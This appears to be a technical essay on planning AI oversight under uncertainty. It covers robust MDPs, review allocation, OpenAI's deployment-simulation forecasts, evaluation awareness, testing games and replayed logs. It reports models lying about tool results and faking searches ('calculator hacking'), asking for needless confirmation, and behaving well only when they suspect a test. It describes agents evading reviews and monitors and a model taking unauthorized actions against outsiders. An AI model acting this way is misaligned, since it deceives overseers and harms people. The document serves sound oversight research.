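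Doyle also suggested widening the margin, at some loss of optimality, by designing the estimator as if the system contained extra noise. In the example with both gains at 10, the real disturbance has an intensity of 60. If the designer adds a fictitious disturbance of intensity 24 to the equation for x₂, the loop tolerates a gain up to 4.8% too high instead of 1%, but its average cost is 25% higher when the model is correct. With a fictitious disturbance of intensity 99, the loop tolerates a gain up to 9% too high, and its average cost is 63% higher than with none.

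### Planning for a set of models

Robust control makes this trade explicit. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, the models to treat as possible, and looks for the controller that performs best under the least favorable one. In Doyle's example, the set might contain every *m* from 0.9 to 1.1, which rules out the controller with both gains at 10. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski generalized the idea in *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), where the planner knows only that the data lie in some set, and a solution must satisfy its constraints for every value in that set.

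Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, applied this approach to Markov decision processes. An ordinary planner gives each state *s* a value V(s), the most reward it can expect from there on. The robust version replaces the single estimate of what happens next with a set P(s, a) for each state and action:

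V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)] }

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. To solve the equation, the planner starts with a guess for every state's value. In each state, it evaluates every action under the least favorable probabilities in the set, keeps the action with the best result, and updates the state's value to that result. Each round of updates multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge.

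Suppose letting an agent's next command run without review saves time worth 1 unit, and harm would be a loss of 40 units. If the estimated chance of harm is 2%, skipping the review gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, so an ordinary planner skips it. If the set allows any chance from 1% to 4%, the worst case is 4%, where skipping the review gains 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 on average, so a robust planner sends the command to a reviewer.

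Iyengar measured how much reward such caution gives up in *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the technical report behind the article. The tests used three randomly generated problems about when to stop a process, with the probabilities estimated from simulated data. When the estimates were right, a robust policy built for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy. In the worst case within the set, it earned more than 2.5 times as much. The robust policy is by definition the best one in the worst case, so it had to do better there, but the sizes of the two differences suggest that a modest loss can provide a lot of protection. Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary.

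### What rectangularity assumes

The robust equation is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular. This means that an imaginary opponent choosing the worst case can pick the probabilities for each state and action independently. The set is called rectangular because, in a rectangle, any horizontal position can be paired with any vertical one.

Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its color. Before the draw, the chance of red is exactly one third, however many of the others are blue. A rectangular set lets the opponent assume a different mix at each stage. The opponent can assume no blue balls at the first stage, so that the chance of "not green" is one third, and 60 blue balls at the second, so that the chance of red given "not green"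 is also one third. The worst-case chance of red is then one ninth, and a planner would turn down a good bet because of two assumptions that cannot both be true of the same urn.

The same thing can happen to the overseer in the running example, where either 20 of the day's 24 harmful actions are writes and 4 are edits, or all 24 are edits. A rectangular set built from these figures also allows 20 harmful writes and 24 harmful edits on the same day. The best policy against that impossible day is to review every write, which misses all 24 harms if they move to the edits. In this example, rectangularity both exaggerates the danger and leads the overseer to the policy most exposed to the actual danger.

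In a rectangular set, the opponent can also choose new probabilities every time a state comes up, so the planner can't use past outcomes to predict future ones. This suits a system whose conditions keep changing. If the true probabilities are unknown but fixed, a planner who uses a rectangular set loses the benefit of learning about them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory picks at random and earns 2.37. A policy that tries one action, sees the result and then always makes the right choice earns 4.29, out of a possible 4.74.

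*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that full independence can make policies too cautious, which is why researchers have proposed weaker assumptions. One version lets the opponent choose separately for each state but not for each action within a state. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), dropping rectangularity altogether makes the results less cautious but the problems harder to solve. Grand-Clément shows that, without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. An overseer with only a few policies and scenarios can avoid this difficulty by computing every combination.

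### Three ways to split the reviews

In the running example, let *a* be the share of the 2,000 daily reviews that goes to database writes. Reviewers then check a share *a* of the writes and a share (1 − *a*)/4 of the edits. If the agent's behavior is fixed, the expected number of missed harms is

20 · (1 − a) + 4 · [1 − (1 − a)/4] = 23 − 19a.

If all 24 harms move to the less reviewed kind of action, that kind is the edits whenever *a* is at least 0.2, and the number missed is

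24 · [1 − (1 − a)/4] = 18 + 6a.

Below 0.2, the writes are the less reviewed kind, and the number missed is 24 · (1 − *a*), which rises as *a* falls.

The worst-case policy sets *a* = 0.2, which is the random review described earlier. It misses 19.2 harms a day whether or not the harms move. Any other split misses more if the harms move.

An overseer could instead minimize the largest regret. With fixed behavior, the best policy reviews every write and misses 4, so the regret of any split is 19 − 19*a*. If the harms move, the best policy misses 19.2, so the regret is 6*a* − 1.2. The largest regret is smallest at *a* = 0.808, where both regrets are about 3.6.

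The overseer could also minimize expected misses. If the harms move with probability *p*, increasing *a* changes the expected misses in proportion to 25*p* − 19. The best choice is therefore to review every write if *p* is below 76% and to switch to *a* = 0.2 if *p* is above 76%.

| Policy | Writes reviewed per day | Missed if behavior is fixed | Missed if harms move | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
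| Fewest expected misses, *p* below 76% | 2,000 | 4 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Smallest largest regret | 1,616 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 3.6 |
| Best worst case | 400 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 15.2 |

The worst-case criterion requires a complete list of possibilities but no probabilities, and it puts avoiding the worst possibility ahead of any losses in the others. Here it accepts 15.2 more misses a day if behavior stays fixed, in order to prevent 4.8 if the harms move. That could make sense if the overseer expects an agent that watches the reviews and reacts to them, but 15.2 extra misses a day is a lot to accept for protection against something unlikely.

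Minimizing the largest regret also works without probabilities and gives a compromise. But the answer depends on which policies are available, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose a new tool would miss only 10 harms if harms moved, but 30 if they did not. The tool's largest regret is 26, so it is never the choice under this criterion. Adding it still raises the regret of every other policy when harms move, and the preferred *a* drops from 0.81 to 0.44.

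Choosing by expected cost uses the most information and leaves the most room for error. The overseer needs a probability that the harms will move, which can't be estimated from old logs and may depend on the policy. But the overseer only has to decide whether that probability is above or below 76%. A mistake near 76% matters little, because all splits from 0.2 to 1 then give almost the same expected result.

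### When the set is wrong

The main objection to robust planning is that its guarantee fails if the truth lies outside the uncertainty set, which someone has to choose. The worst-case policy misses at most 19.2 a day within the set, but it would miss 48 if the edits contained 40 harmful actions.

A set that is too wide is also useless. Suppose the overseer allows for any number of the 10,000 daily actions being harmful. With 2,000 reviews, the worst case under every policy is that all 8,000 unreviewed actions are harmful, so the criterion can no longer rank the policies. If the overseer can switch off the agent, it should do so.

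Instead of guessing a range, the overseer can choose a confidence level and build the set from data. Iyengar's sets contain every probability that is statistically close enough to the observed frequencies. The cutoff is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Nilim and El Ghaoui favor similar sets in an earlier short paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and warn that simple intervals around each probability can lead to very conservative policies.

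The details of such a set can matter a great deal for rare harms. Suppose an audit of 100 edits finds no harm, which is likely if the true rate is one in 2,000. Iyengar's main measure of distance excludes any outcome that never occurred in the data, so the set contains only a harm rate of zero, and an overseer who used it to plan for the worst case would still assume that edits are perfectly safe. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets measure the distance in the opposite direction. At 95% confidence, they allow a harm rate of up to about 1.9%, or 152 harmful edits a day. The 1.9% figure is rough because the cutoff relies on a large-sample approximation, but the difference between the two kinds of set is real.

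Building the set from data also accounts only for noise. If the simulator is misspecified, more data shrinks the set around the wrong answer, which makes the planner more confident but no more accurate.

Another reply is to build the set from a few specific scenarios instead of a statistical range. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that planning against a finite list of scenarios multiplies the computing time only by the length of the list. An overseer could list three: the harms stay where they are, the harms move to the edits, and the edits were always worse than they appear in the logs. The list may still leave something out, but other people can read it and add to it, which is much harder with a statistical cutoff.

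The overseer can also use the set to limit damage without planning entirely for the worst case. Suppose the overseer will accept at most 22 misses a day if the harms move. Of the policies that meet this limit, *a* = 0.67 has the fewest misses under fixed behavior, at 10.3 a day. Compared with the worst-case policy, it has 2.8 more misses a day if the harms move and 8.9 fewer if behavior stays fixed.

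Finally, the overseer can choose a policy by any method and then follow Doyle's advice to test its margin. For reviewing every write, the margins are the break-even points from the worked example. The random review becomes better only if more than 76% of the harmful writes move, or if the edits contain more than 80 harmful actions. These figures don't measure how likely such errors are, but the overseer can use them to decide what to look for. The overseer should also test combinations of errors, because some errors are harmful only together.

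### Which errors matter

Planning for every possible error is wasteful if most errors hardly affect the result. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) measured how much errors affect the result for an AI system that decides which test results to show a person, such as a doctor making diagnoses. The doctor learns how much weight a test deserves only by seeing its results, and infers unseen results from the ones shown. The system uses a model of this process to choose what to show in each of 600 rounds, balancing good decisions now against learning that improves later ones.

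The experiment used two tests with a correlation of 0.8, only one of which the doctor could see in each round. The researchers put an error into one input of the planner at a time, then ran the resulting plan in the correct model, with 80 repeats for each size of error. They scored a plan by dividing the loss of the best plan by its own loss, so 100% is a perfect score. With errors of 10%, every plan kept at least 98.4% on average. With errors of 50%, the cost depended heavily on which input was wrong:

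- An error in how fast the doctor learns cost 1.5%.
- An error in the correlation, where the planner uses it to calculate losses, cost 9.4%.
- An error in the same correlation, where the planner uses it to predict how the doctor fills in unseen results, cost 19.0%.

The same wrong number did about twice as much damage in one part of the planner as in another, so an error's size is a poor guide to its importance. The exact percentages matter less because they come from one small invented problem. Guan and colleagues kept the wrong correlations below 1, so overestimates could not exceed 25%.

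None of these errors changed the model's structure. If a planner treats the tests as independent, showing the same test every time looks optimal. In a separate experiment with two tests, Guan and colleagues found that the best policy of that kind scored 93% when the correlation was 0.5, but only 53% when it was 0.99. They also proved that such policies can do arbitrarily badly when the planner gives enough weight to the distant future.

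An overseer can run a similar test by changing one assumption in the simulator at a time, planning again, and scoring the new policy in the original simulator. Assumptions that barely change the score need little further study. But the test covers only quantities already in the simulator. If the simulator cannot represent harm that shifts when the overseer changes what gets reviewed, the overseer could vary every number in it without discovering that reviewing every write might miss all 24 harms.

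## OpenAI's simulated deployments

A chatbot's behavior with millions of users can't be described by a few numbers that an engineer could vary one at a time, as in a controller's model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested their simulator by comparing its forecasts with what happened later. They took past conversations with one OpenAI model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after its release.

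### Forecasting from old conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
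4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Ordinary safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they are difficult, so their failure rates don't show how often a model fails in normal use. A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

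The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information. The researchers excluded conversations that came from business customers, had attached files, or came from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

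They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly failures of honesty or effort, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded every reply, and for those nine it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers.

The main test concerned GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

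### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes in how often models produced unsafe content. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of unsafe content. Over three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so it could not predict a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

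The forecast rates were usually close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, such as forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when there are really 10. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For the 20 behaviors of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

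The registered tests used a stricter score. If a forecast says that a behavior will occur in a share *f* of replies, and it really occurs in a share *q*, the penalty is

−[q · ln(f) + (1 − q) · ln(1 − f)],

which is smallest when *f* = *q*. On average over the categories, the simulation had a lower penalty than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, with a p-value of 0.047. That result is only suggestive, because the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher.

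| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviors affect the average penalty most, so a few of them decided the result. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it predicted that invented facts would halve, and they rose instead. Without the invented facts category, the simulation's average penalty would have been lower than that of the old rates.

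Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the old rate is bound to be a poor forecast where there was a large change, and an overseer doesn't know in advance where that will be, only what the simulation predicts. The simulation predicted changes of at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. Of those eight, five moved in the predicted direction, and the forecast was closer than the old rate in four. A large predicted change was therefore a good reason to look more closely at a behavior, but a weak reason to reassign reviewers immediately.

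The search for new kinds of misbehavior did well, though the evidence is limited. It would have found calculator hacking when applied to GPT-5.1 in retrospect. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This was the only significant new misbehavior the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. It was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the search would find something rare.

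### Two sources of error

Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4, which did it about 21 times as often as forecast. To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Let *F* be the original forecast, *S* the rate in this second simulation, and *A* the actual rate. Then

F/A = (F/S) · (S/A).

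*F* and *S* come from the same model and simulator and differ only in the conversations, so *F/S* measures the error from using old conversations. *S* and *A* come from the same model and period of use, so *S/A* measures the error from the environment, meaning any difference between the simulator and the real product. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the errors partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21-fold, so the environment alone must account for at least an eightfold error.

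Although people may use a new model differently, their requests probably changed little in the few months between releases, while the simulator ran the models through different software from the real product. Williams and colleagues suspect that this software was the main cause and have since fixed it. Misbehavior with tools may be especially sensitive to such differences, because a small change in how a tool responds can decide whether the misbehavior occurs.

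More conversations would not have helped, so this simulator was misspecified. But a developer can look for environment errors before a release by running the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the simulated rates with its known rates. GPT-5.2 already did some calculator hacking, so this check might have revealed the problem in time.

The choice of conversations affects the error more when they are old or come from another source. Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents as for the others. WildChat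 consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it contains few of the situations in which agents misbehave.

Even recent logs may be out of date. The rate of a typical behavior varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those periods. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the latest conversations might have worked better than sampling from the whole period.

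### Staffing a review team from the forecast

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot writes a million replies a day. An automated grader flags every case of calculator hacking and every lie about tools, and people review the flagged replies. For each behavior, the company hires just enough reviewers to handle the forecast number of cases. The example uses GPT-5.4's rates for both behaviors.

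| | Cases per day | Unreviewed, staffed by simulation | Unreviewed, staffed by old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 352 | 335 | 242 |
| Lying about tools | 2,068 | 86 | 1,418 |

The calculator team expected 17 cases a day but gets 352, so after 30 days it has a backlog of about 10,000. For this behavior, the company would have done better to assume that nothing would change.

Across both behaviors, using the simulation is still much better than using the old rates, leaving 421 cases a day unreviewed instead of 1,660. The simulation's 21-fold error on the rare behavior leaves fewer cases unreviewed than the old rate's threefold error on the common one. Comparing errors as ratios is therefore misleading if the overseer cares about the number of unreviewed cases.

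This mistake is also easy to discover. On the first day, the grader flags 352 cases of calculator hacking instead of 17, and the company can move reviewers or hire more. Mistakes about rare failures take much longer to correct. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in about 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations could be the one that matters most, but it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

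### From robots to coding agents

The idea of a sim-to-real gap comes from robotics. Programs trained in simulators often failed on real robots, where friction, delays, lighting or sensor noise differed from the simulation.

One remedy, which became popular in the late 2010s, is domain randomization. Researchers vary such properties at random during training, so that the program has to work across many simulated worlds and the real one may seem like another variation. Like robust control, the method uses a set of simulators, but it usually optimizes the average result instead of the worst. Its success therefore depends on which properties the designer varies and how often each variation appears.

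For AI agents, much of the gap comes from the tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Nobody can restore all those services to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

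They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model more to work with:

- the tool responses from the original run
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool calls and responses
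- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, and another judge might notice other differences. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use, which is more reassuring than the judge's result.

### When the agent knows it is in a test

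A simulator can reproduce every file and tool response and still mispredict what an agent will do in deployment, if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models this problem mathematically. A developer decides whether to deploy an agent that may be aligned or misaligned. Each time the agent acts, it chooses a good action or a bad one, and an aligned agent prefers the good one. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets nothing if it is not deployed, and its actions in tests matter to it only through their effect on deployment.

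If the agent knows when it is in a test, the developer can't use the test to tell an aligned agent from a misaligned one, because both take the good action there. Running more tests of this kind doesn't help, since the misaligned agent behaves well in all of them and takes the bad action once deployed.

Now suppose the agent has imperfect recall, as in the testing game described earlier, so it cannot tell tests from deployment or remember previous tests. The developer runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in all of them. Every occasion looks the same to the agent, so it has to use one probability *p* of taking the good action throughout. For a misaligned agent, the expected payoff is

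p^N · [(1 − p) · R − p].

Here p^N is the chance of passing every test, and the expression in brackets is what deployment is then worth to the agent. The payoff is largest at

p = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1).

If *R* = 1 and there is one test, a misaligned agent takes the good action, and so passes, 25% of the time. With five tests, it takes the good action 42% of the time but passes all five only 1.3% of the time. A higher *R* makes the agent more patient. If *R* = 9, 13% of misaligned agents pass 10 tests, and about 0.2% pass 50. It is never worthwhile for a misaligned agent to behave well every time, because it would then only lose from being deployed.

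The agent may also notice clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests still catch almost every misaligned agent, provided that each possible clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in any test. The method can therefore work even if the agent recognizes some tests. It can fail if a clue appears only in real use, because the agent can behave well until it sees that clue. A developer applying this result should ask what a deployed agent could see that no test contains.

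The developer could instead hide the number of tests from an agent that remembers them all. This works only if the developer can commit in advance to deploying the agent at a random point, even though it may be misaligned. Chen and colleagues show that without that commitment, testing gives the developer no advantage. If the agent has imperfect recall, the developer can catch misalignment without any commitment.

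Language models fit the assumption of imperfect recall fairly well when each conversation starts without memory of the others. But the theoretical model also depends on tests offering the same choice as deployment. If an agent is waiting for a rare opportunity that nobody has simulated, passing a thousand ordinary tests reveals little about what it will do when that opportunity comes.

### How suspicion distorts the results

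Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking which came from tests. The model classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its chain of thought also showed signs of suspicion that it was being tested much more often in ordinary alignment tests than in real use, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

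Using several measures is sensible because they don't always agree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six measures of awareness in open models and finds that their results are barely correlated. A model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognize one.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer than it is. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely. Suspicion can also make a model act less safely. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably supposed to carry out a risky instruction as part of the test, and then did so.

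The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found reasons to expect simulated tests to be biased in both directions. After models took unauthorized actions against outsiders during one of its cybersecurity tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would do something similar. In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether the online services they were using were simulated. The test overestimates how often a model would act badly in real use if the model does so because it thinks nobody real is affected, and underestimates it if the model holds back because it suspects its alignment is being tested.

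Models' suspicions that they are in an alignment test, or that their tool results are fabricated, make it hard to compare them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted the most serious unauthorized step in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. Anthropic's later models attempted the step in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the step in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate in real use could be lower.

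Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to ignore misbehavior by a model that believes it is in a simulation, because models can hold that belief in real use too. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and in follow-up experiments it often justified this with evidence that did not support it. It also continued in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that continuing would harm a real person. A more realistic simulator would not fix that kind of reasoning.

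The same problem affects newer deployment simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol on all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion of being tested. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unvoiced suspicion might contribute. According to the newsletter Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra's awareness had weakened Apollo's tests of the model.

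Astra may also have fewer flags because the monitor misses more of its misbehavior, and this is harder to rule out. The monitor judges a model by its chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehavior less than 47% as often as Sol's, Astra would have misbehaved more than Sol despite having fewer flags. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned, so missed misbehavior seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in flags, but the flag counts alone can't show that Astra misbehaves less.

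### Making tests more realistic

Replaying real conversations makes a test realistic, but it only covers situations that have already come up. To study rarer situations, evaluators often use an automated auditor. This is a model that invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while the model under test responds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) tests two ways of making these scenarios more convincing.

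In one, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool response. A copy of the model under test criticizes the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the model compare complete audits with real conversations. The rate at which the model judged the audit more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. These rates are far below 50%, so the models could still usually tell the difference.

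The other technique runs the model inside the software that coding agents use in practice, with the same instructions and tool descriptions. On coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but the other models stayed at 3% or below. Combining the two techniques worked better than using either alone.

Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the original audits, but it often went along with harm in the more realistic audits, where the harm was part of routine work. It sometimes did so after noting the problem in its reasoning. An overseer who relied on the original audits would have underestimated this risk.

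However, realistic scenarios tend to drift away from what the evaluator wanted to test, most of all with GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a similar amount of extra computation for longer audits with more attempts, the worst attempts showed more misbehavior but looked less realistic. More attempts are better for finding out what a model might do under pressure, while realism matters more when the evaluator suspects that the model is behaving well only for the test.

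### Forecasts under a new oversight policy

Williams and colleagues forecast how a new model will behave under existing conditions, but an overseer choosing between policies needs a forecast for each one. In the running example, even a perfect forecast under the current reviews would not show whether the harms would move to the edits once reviewers checked every write.

As with READY's replayed runs, simulating existing conditions is enough if people review replies only after the conversation ends. The overseer can then use the forecast rates to divide the reviewers' time. If a reviewer can block an action, simulating a single reply does not show what the model does after a block. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but they were not trying to predict how a model would respond to new restrictions.

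An overseer could build the policy into the simulator, so that a simulated tool refuses whatever a reviewer would block and the agent continues from there. Companies already simulate reactions similarly to compare versions of an agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated tools and simulated customers who respond to whatever the agent says. Across four versions that Nubank had already used, scores in simulation correlated highly with scores in real conversations. The team didn't need exact rates because it was looking for versions worth trying on real customers.

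Nubank then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for one agent. In a live comparison, the new model raised the share of customers who solved their problem without human help by 8.82 percentage points. The simulator's maker helped write the study, and four versions are a small sample for judging a correlation. The live result, however, doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. An overseer would need to run the same kind of live trial to test a new review policy.

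## Replayed logs and randomized reviews of AI agents

A live trial like Nubank's is practical for one or two policies, but an overseer may have dozens to compare. Judging them all from records of the agent at work would take fewer resources. One way is to replay old logs as if a new policy had been in force, which treats the logs as a simulator. Another is to choose at random which actions to review, record each action's probability of being reviewed, and use the outcomes to estimate how other policies would perform. Unlike OpenAI's simulated deployments, neither approach needs a model of the agent's tools.

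### How quickly a replay goes wrong

Changing one of an agent's actions changes what the agent sees next, so the rest of the recorded run may not show what would have happened. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon this makes a log useless when a different model takes over a partly finished task. Such a handover can save money on easy steps or rescue a struggling agent.

Gonuguntla first had a model work through software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real bug reports. Gonuguntla then returned to the points 30% and 70% of the way through each run, rebuilt the files by repeating the recorded commands, and started two new runs from each point. Another model took over in one of them, while the same model continued in the other as a control for differences that arise even without a switch. The study had about 900 runs and used two open models, Qwen3-4B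 and the stronger Qwen3-14B. Errors in the rebuilding cannot explain the results, because 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code as before.

A replayed state counts as valid only while the new run has taken exactly the recorded actions.

| Switch | Valid states, other model takes over | Valid states, same model continues |
|---|---|---|
| To the stronger model, early | 3.2% | 27.3% |
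| To the stronger model, late | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| To the weaker model, early | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| To the weaker model, late | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch to the stronger model, a replay would evaluate almost 97% of the remaining steps in situations that never arose. The controls for these switches had a match rate of only 27.3%, because the smaller model's output varied even with its randomness setting at zero. The switches to the weaker model give a cleaner comparison, since the larger model mostly repeated itself when it continued alone. Exact matching is strict because a differently worded command with the same effect ends the match, but it applies equally to the controls.

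Gonuguntla also tested whether replay could predict if a switch would lead to a solved problem. Replay predicted that the new model would do as well after taking over as it had when it worked on the same problem from the start. Depending on the kind of switch, 97% to 100% of these predictions were right, but only because nearly every run failed. Replay was wrong in all five cases where it predicted success or the run succeeded. It missed three successes and predicted two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

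This second result is weak evidence, because the models solved only 0% to 3% of the problems in their original runs and only three of the 356 scored switches led to a success. Picking two of the 356 at random as successes would also have had a 98% chance of getting both wrong. Replay was therefore no help here, but it might do better with capable agents. The study also used only one agent program and two small, compressed models, and Gonuguntla does not claim to have shown that replay ranks policies wrongly. The finding that recorded states soon become invalid is firmer, because it comes from hundreds of switches and does not depend on whether the agents succeed.

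Unlike a switch of models, a review leaves the run as recorded if the reviewer approves the action, so a replay stays valid until the reviewer would first have blocked or changed something. If that happened in 5% of reviews, only 36% of the replayed runs would still be valid after 20 reviews. An overseer could use such a replay to estimate how much work a policy creates early in a run, but not whether the later part would go well.

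Forking live runs, as Gonuguntla did, gives the true result of an intervention. Developers can also use forked runs to train a controller that decides when to take over. But every combination of policy and fork needs a new run. The overseer must also be able to restore the environment, which is possible for a folder of code but not once the agent has sent an email.

### Weighting the runs that match

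Off-policy evaluation uses runs recorded under an old policy to estimate how well a new policy would do, without guessing how a run would have continued after a change. It gives more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one would. Each decision in a run has a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice divided by the probability that the old policy would make it. The product of these ratios is the run's importance weight, *w*. The estimate is the average of *w* times the outcome across runs.

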